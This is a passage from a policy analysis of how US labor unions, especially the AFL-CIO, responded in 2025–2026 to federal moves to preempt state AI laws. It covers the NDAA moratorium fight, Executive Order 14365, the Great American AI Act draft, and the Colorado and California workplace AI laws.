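Eleven unions in the arts and media, including SAG-AFTRA, Actors' Equity, the musicians' union and the Writers Guild of America East, welcomed the omission on 8 December. They said in *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025), a statement from the AFL-CIO's Department for Professional Employees, that state laws protected performers and journalists from deepfakes and that no equivalent federal protections existed. They took a softer line than Shuler, supporting federal legislation that would bring "predictability and uniformity" but objecting to a halt on state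 laws "before Congress acts". This makes sense for performers, whose images can cross state lines in seconds, whereas a nurse whose hospital uses scheduling software can get most of what she needs from one state's law.

The House passed the compromise bill 312 to 112 on 10 December, and the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on 17 December. Trump signed it the next day, a week after signing the executive order against state AI laws.

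### Why the negotiators dropped it

The committee disagreement that Rogers cited and the missing coalition that Scalise described both reflected substantive objections. The Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House* attributed the resistance to states' rights and a general feeling that Congress should write a national framework before blocking state AI laws.

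Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the defeat mainly to the lack of a federal framework, arguing that Cruz, Scalise and their industry backers had overreached by twice proposing to block state laws without a meaningful replacement. However, Insurance Journal reported that some proposals circulating in Congress included a narrow set of federal standards. The sponsors may have been more willing to compromise than they appeared, but they never published a text that could have won over members such as Wittman or Schatz.

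Republican dissent explains much of the outcome, but it was not enough by itself. Unlike the summer's budget bill, the NDAA could not pass the Senate on Republican votes alone. Even a united party would have had to find seven Democrats or gamble that Democrats would not vote down a defense bill. Republican divisions made that gamble much less attractive. Because Rogers opposed the measure and defense committee members in both chambers resisted it, the sponsors could not get it into the bill that Democrats would vote on.

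There is little evidence that union lobbying changed anyone's position. Schatz had objected before Shuler wrote, Wittman spoke on the day of her letter, and Rogers had declared his opposition by the end of that week. None of them cited a union. Transformer credited child safety groups, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders, but did not mention organized labor. MacKenzie did list unions, along with state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and whistleblowers, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, but that was an advocacy group's announcement thanking its own side.

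Unions may still have helped keep Democrats united. Markey and Warren listed "AI-fueled workplace technology" among the dangers states should be free to address, and unions had been making that argument to Congress since May. But Democrats were the easiest members to persuade, and most had opposed the moratorium all year.

### What labor lost in the same bill

The final NDAA also left out Section 1110 of the House's defense bill, which unions badly wanted. It would have barred the Defense Department from spending money to carry out an executive order Trump signed in March 2025. That order ended collective bargaining for more than a million federal workers, including most of the department's civilian employees. Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat who also signed the Matsui letter on AI, added Section 1110 in committee with the support of three Republicans, and the House passed it in September.

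The White House objected that Section 1110 would undermine the president's authority over the executive branch. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), an AFL-CIO affiliate, says in *Department of Defense* that the AFL-CIO lobbied with it and other unions to keep the section. The Federal Workers Alliance (2025) asked congressional leaders on 3 December to keep it. Sixteen House Republicans urged senators to support the section, but among Republican senators only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska pushed for it, according to a source quoted in Government Executive's *House strips its own provision protecting Defense civilians’ union rights from NDAA* (2025).

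On the day that the arts and media unions celebrated, AFGE called on House members to reject the bill and to vote down the "rule", the resolution that sets the terms of debate and must pass before the House can take up the bill. The engineers' union IFPTE, which had signed the civil-society letter on AI, joined the effort. According to IFPTE's *House Passes NDAA Without Protecting DOD Union Rights*, the opponents had enough votes until Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders persuaded members of their party to change sides. Norcross then moved to send the bill back to restore the section, but his motion failed.

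In *Senate Passes NDAA Without DOD Worker’s Union Rights*, IFPTE welcomed the final law's ban on layoffs and hiring freezes at Navy shipyards and its requirement that the Defense Department justify civilian job cuts to Congress. But the law did not restore workers' right to bargain.

Trump wanted the AI measure in the bill and Section 1110 out, and he got only the second. Enough Republicans were willing to oppose him over state authority and child safety to keep the AI measure out, but very few senators would do so for federal unions. Hawley, who had backed bargaining legislation for private-sector workers, said in Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Begin Bucking Trump on Government Union Rights* (2025) that government was "a different situation" because its employees already had extra protections. If unions could not persuade Senate Republicans on collective bargaining, their central concern,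 they probably did not persuade many on AI.

The comparison is imperfect because keeping a disputed measure out of a compromise text is easier than getting one in. The Senate's bill had nothing like Section 1110, so unions needed senators to accept a new provision. On AI, they only needed the negotiators not to add preemption.

Unions also saw the advantage of attaching their own measure, Section 1110, to a must-pass bill. IFPTE president Matt Biggs told Government Executive that the White House "wouldn't have vetoed" it as part of the NDAA but could have vetoed it as a separate bill. The AI measure's backers made much the same calculation. But Section 1110 concerned the Defense Department's own workforce, and it had gone through a committee and a House vote in public. Norcross offered Section 1110's language again in June 2026, for the next year's defense bill.

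## How did the AFL-CIO respond to the executive order and later federal proposals?

The AFL-CIO does not seem to have issued a statement of its own when Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Shuler had also not mentioned the leaked draft in her November letter. Two of the federation's affiliates condemned the signed order. In the spring of 2026, the federation joined other groups in criticizing the order and asking Congress for national rules on workplace AI that would let states set stricter ones.

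### What Trump ordered

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executive order as published in the Federal Register, begins with Trump's complaints about state AI laws. He wrote that 50 sets of rules made compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some states forced companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some laws reached beyond state borders. The only law he singled out was Colorado's, one of the two state laws that dealt most directly with automated hiring and firing. He argued that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might make AI models "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

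Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Like the leaked draft, the order allows the task force to argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, among other grounds. The attorney general told staff about the task force on 9 January 2026, in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

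The commerce secretary had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include at least those that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may force AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. An employer that uses AI hiring software is a deployer, so Illinois's rule that employers must give notice of their AI use could have been listed if the Commerce Department thought it violated employers' free speech.

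Trump told the Commerce Department to deny states on the list part of the funding from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, which the Senate's version of the moratorium had also used as leverage in June 2025. His threat was narrower than the Senate's, covering only "non-deployment" money, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allows. He also told every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. These could require a state to have no conflicting AI law, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it received the grant.

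The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. The theory seems to be that a company deceives its customers if it changes an accurate answer to satisfy a state. In hiring, the argument would be that a law against discriminatory results makes software companies falsify applicants' scores. That assumes the original scores were accurate, which a rejected applicant is likely to dispute.

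Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The draft was to let states legislate on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Worker protection is not among these subjects or among Trump's aims for a national framework, which were to protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. The exemption for state governments would probably cover New York's law on the state's own AI systems, which protects public employees' union contracts. It would not cover the Illinois or Colorado laws. But Trump left room for "other topics", so his advisers could have added worker protection later.

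The exemptions are also weaker than they look, because under the order's text they limit only what the advisers could propose to Congress. The task force remained free to sue over a child safety law. The Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*, an analysis from a think tank close to the labor movement, instead describes the exemptions as exclusions from legal challenges.

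### What the order could do to state laws

None of this voids a state law by itself. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the order depends on the Commerce Department referring a law to the task force, the Justice Department suing, and a court granting an injunction. The task force doesn't have to wait for a referral, though, because Trump let it sue over laws that the Commerce Department had not listed. The state can go on enforcing its law until a judge grants an injunction.

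The order could still discourage states from passing AI laws, and the Economic Policy Institute predicted that it "may have a strong chilling effect". Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that makes employers tell applicants when software has screened them. Legislators can't be sure whether the Commerce Department will call the bill onerous, because Trump defined neither "onerous" nor "AI". If they pass it, the state would have to pay to defend a lawsuit and might lose grants for an unrelated program. Most of the job applicants who would benefit don't know that software screened them, so they won't ask their legislators to support the bill.

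The grant agreements may be the most serious part of the order for workers. A state that signed one would in effect accept a moratorium on its own law without a vote in Congress. But agencies only had to assess whether they could impose this condition, and a state could turn down the money or go to court.

After the executive order, Martin Looney, the Democratic leader of Connecticut's Senate, said the state would still pursue broad AI regulation, according to PBS. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety law for large AI developers, said that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court". Both were among the politicians least likely to be deterred, so their reactions are weak evidence of how undecided legislators would respond.

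### From protest to a federal floor

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called the order "outrageous and likely illegal" in a union statement. She said it would nullify enforcement of all current and future state AI laws, though the order could not do that without the courts. Her main concern was schools and children. She praised Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI for working with her union, and her tone was friendlier than Shuler's had been toward "Big Tech".

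The Communications Workers of America (CWA) was more concerned with jobs and privacy. It accused Trump of "holding communities hostage" by threatening rural broadband funding. The union represents telecommunications workers, so it had an interest in that funding as well as in the state laws. But the order spared funds for building networks, so the risk to rural broadband was smaller than the union implied.

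The AFL-CIO next turned to the states. Shuler held a press conference at the California State Capitol in Sacramento with the leaders of the California, Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina federations, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. The date of a repost in the Maritime Trades Department's *Federation* (2026) suggests that this was in early February 2026. The leaders demanded state rules on AI and warned that candidates who wanted labor's support would have to back those rules. The AFL-CIO's announcement criticized Newsom, California's Democratic governor, for vetoing the "No Robo Bosses Act" but did not mention Trump's order, issued less than two months earlier.

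On 20 March the White House released the legislative framework Trump had ordered. In it, the White House called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported. Calemine had attacked similar wording in the Blackburn-Cruz deal the previous June. Tech companies and venture capitalists praised the framework. State lawmakers objected that it would stop them from enforcing rules on safety and discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

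The AFL-CIO first clearly criticized the order after that, in a letter to members of Congress from 40 organizations. The federation had not signed the main joint letters in November, but its technology arm, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, helped the Economic Policy Institute and two other groups lead this one. AFT, CWA, the Service Employees International Union and several civil rights groups also signed. The letter, reprinted in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), had gained two more signers by 7 May.

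The signers wrote that the order "blatantly infringes on states' rights while offering no federal alternative". They wanted Congress to act because not every state was protecting its workers, but they wanted federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". They cited the same party figures as the Gallup poll that Shuler had used in November. They also cited a finding that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted new regulations to protect society, which supports a request for more rules better than the Gallup question did.

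The AFL-CIO's request for federal rules is consistent with its position in November. Shuler asked House members then to oppose "any federal preemption provisions", but the AFL-CIO letter also asked policymakers to follow the federation's principles "when regulating AI". Congress can set minimum federal standards without stopping states from doing more.

Suppose software rejects a warehouse applicant because of her zip code. If Congress required employers to give notice of AI screening as a federal minimum, she would gain that right in a state with no AI hiring law, and in Illinois she would keep the state's ban on using zip codes as a stand-in for race. If Congress made the same requirement a maximum, she would still get notice in both states but would lose the Illinois protection.

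The federal floor the AFL-CIO asked for would be better for workers, but it would do nothing for employers who want one set of rules. Business groups therefore have little reason to support it, and without some of them it would be hard to find enough Republican votes.

Only Congress can provide some of what unions want. Collective bargaining was the first priority in the federation's October 2025 principles, and federal labor law already prevents states from making most rules on bargaining in private companies. The Tech Institute and its partners also worked on proposals of this kind. Their series of briefs began with unemployment insurance and continued with the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. But Shuler was not optimistic about Congress. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*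 quotes her as saying in April, "We have so much potential with legislation, but no one has the will."

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, backed by two more Democrats and two more Republicans. They sought comments on it before formally introducing it, according to the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratoriums, the draft had Democratic sponsors and included federal rules to replace some of the state laws it would displace.

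For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the main laws that Trahan's office identified as affected: a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, part of another on labeling AI-made content, and the laws on the safety of the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" these safety laws, but the text didn't distinguish that from preempting them. States would have kept their labor and civil rights laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

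In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would also have faced outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. For workers, the draft proposed a research hub to study AI's effect on jobs and recommend ways to limit unemployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft also included money for training.

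Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, answered the draft with a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry that put the corporate agenda ahead of workers' rights. AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* describes their statement as "echoing the statement of the AFL-CIO". The AFL-CIO had evidently rejected the draft too, but the arguments in the joint statement are Weingarten's and Nelson's.

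Those arguments were too broad. The draft would not have preempted Illinois's rules on AI in employment, or a law requiring human review before a company fires someone, because both concern how employers use software. The unions had more reason to worry about laws that regulate the companies selling such software. Colorado's original law put duties on developers as well as employers, and a court might have decided that a duty to prevent bias in a hiring tool regulates the tool's development. Writers and performers also had reason to care about California's training-data law, which can help them find out whether a company has used their work.

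The draft also offered workers very little. Research and training may help people who lose their jobs to AI, but they don't entitle anyone to an explanation or an appeal. In the Demand Progress letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (18 June 2026), a group of organizations accepted that the training money, standards and transparency rules were worthwhile, but argued that Congress could pass them "on their own merits". That is a fair point about training money, which is usually popular. It is less convincing about audits and heavy fines for AI companies, which Obernolte and other Republicans probably supported only as part of a deal.

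The draft appeared just before the AFL-CIO's national convention in Minneapolis. Delegates there passed a resolution in which they told politicians that they could stand with Big Tech or with working people but not both, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Shuler told Semafor's Mueller that state legislatures were "where the game is", because "there's not much happening at the federal level". About a week earlier, a bipartisan House group had released one of the most detailed AI bills yet, so her comment suggests that she did not see the bill as a serious opportunity for labor. She also ruled out supporting a data center moratorium, which the building trades opposed.

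### The state rules after the order

Illinois's rules on AI in employment took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. Colorado's AI law never took effect in its original form. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The law firm Proskauer (2026) noted that this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department did not tell Axios whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

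The government's main argument was that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by "compelling and authorizing" discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg (2026). Interstate commerce, the first ground Trump had listed, was not its main argument. Part of the equal protection claim rested on the law's exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, which the Justice Department highlighted in its announcement. That part would not work against a law without such an exemption. The rest is more worrying for unions because, if a ban on discriminatory results forces companies to treat people differently by race or sex, the same objection could apply to Illinois's law, which also bans AI with discriminatory effects.

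By mid-May Colorado had replaced its law, one of the two most important at stake in November 2025, with a weaker one that a Tech Times headline called a "notice-only framework." The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but they had been trying to amend the law since 2025, and the governor had long worried about its cost. The law lost much of its force through the state's own decision, without any preemption by Congress.

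California, by contrast, added new limits on AI. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947, the successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. It bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). He also signed bills requiring more information about layoffs caused by AI, banning AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and stopping employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions. Another bill reserves clinical decisions for licensed health professionals. The order clearly had not deterred California, but this is a weak test of its deterrent effect because the state is large and its Democratic governor was already at odds with Trump.

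Shuler praised the bills as "an essential step forward" and contrasted them with the "self-regulation" that Trump had promoted to technology executives the day before. Lynch, who co-chairs the federation's task force on state AI policy, called California "the first state to finally pass meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace". Her statement is hard to reconcile with Shuler's claim in November 2025 that preemption would roll back "critical protections already enacted". Lynch was celebrating, and she was unfair to Illinois, but her remark supports the view that in 2025 the federation was mainly defending laws that states had yet to pass.

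State federations were still trying to pass state AI laws. Pizarro (2026) reported in *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign* that the AFL-CIO began a campaign in New Jersey in September for the FAIR Act, which covers AI in the workplace. Preemption had also become an issue in the midterm elections. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026), Tom Perriello, a former Democratic congressman writing from the campaign trail, compared preemption to NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement that many union members blame for factory closures.

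It is unclear whether the order has cost any state a grant, or whether supporters have tried to put preemption in the next defense bill, as they did with the last one. New York's safety law for large AI developers, one of the laws the Great American AI Act would have displaced, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
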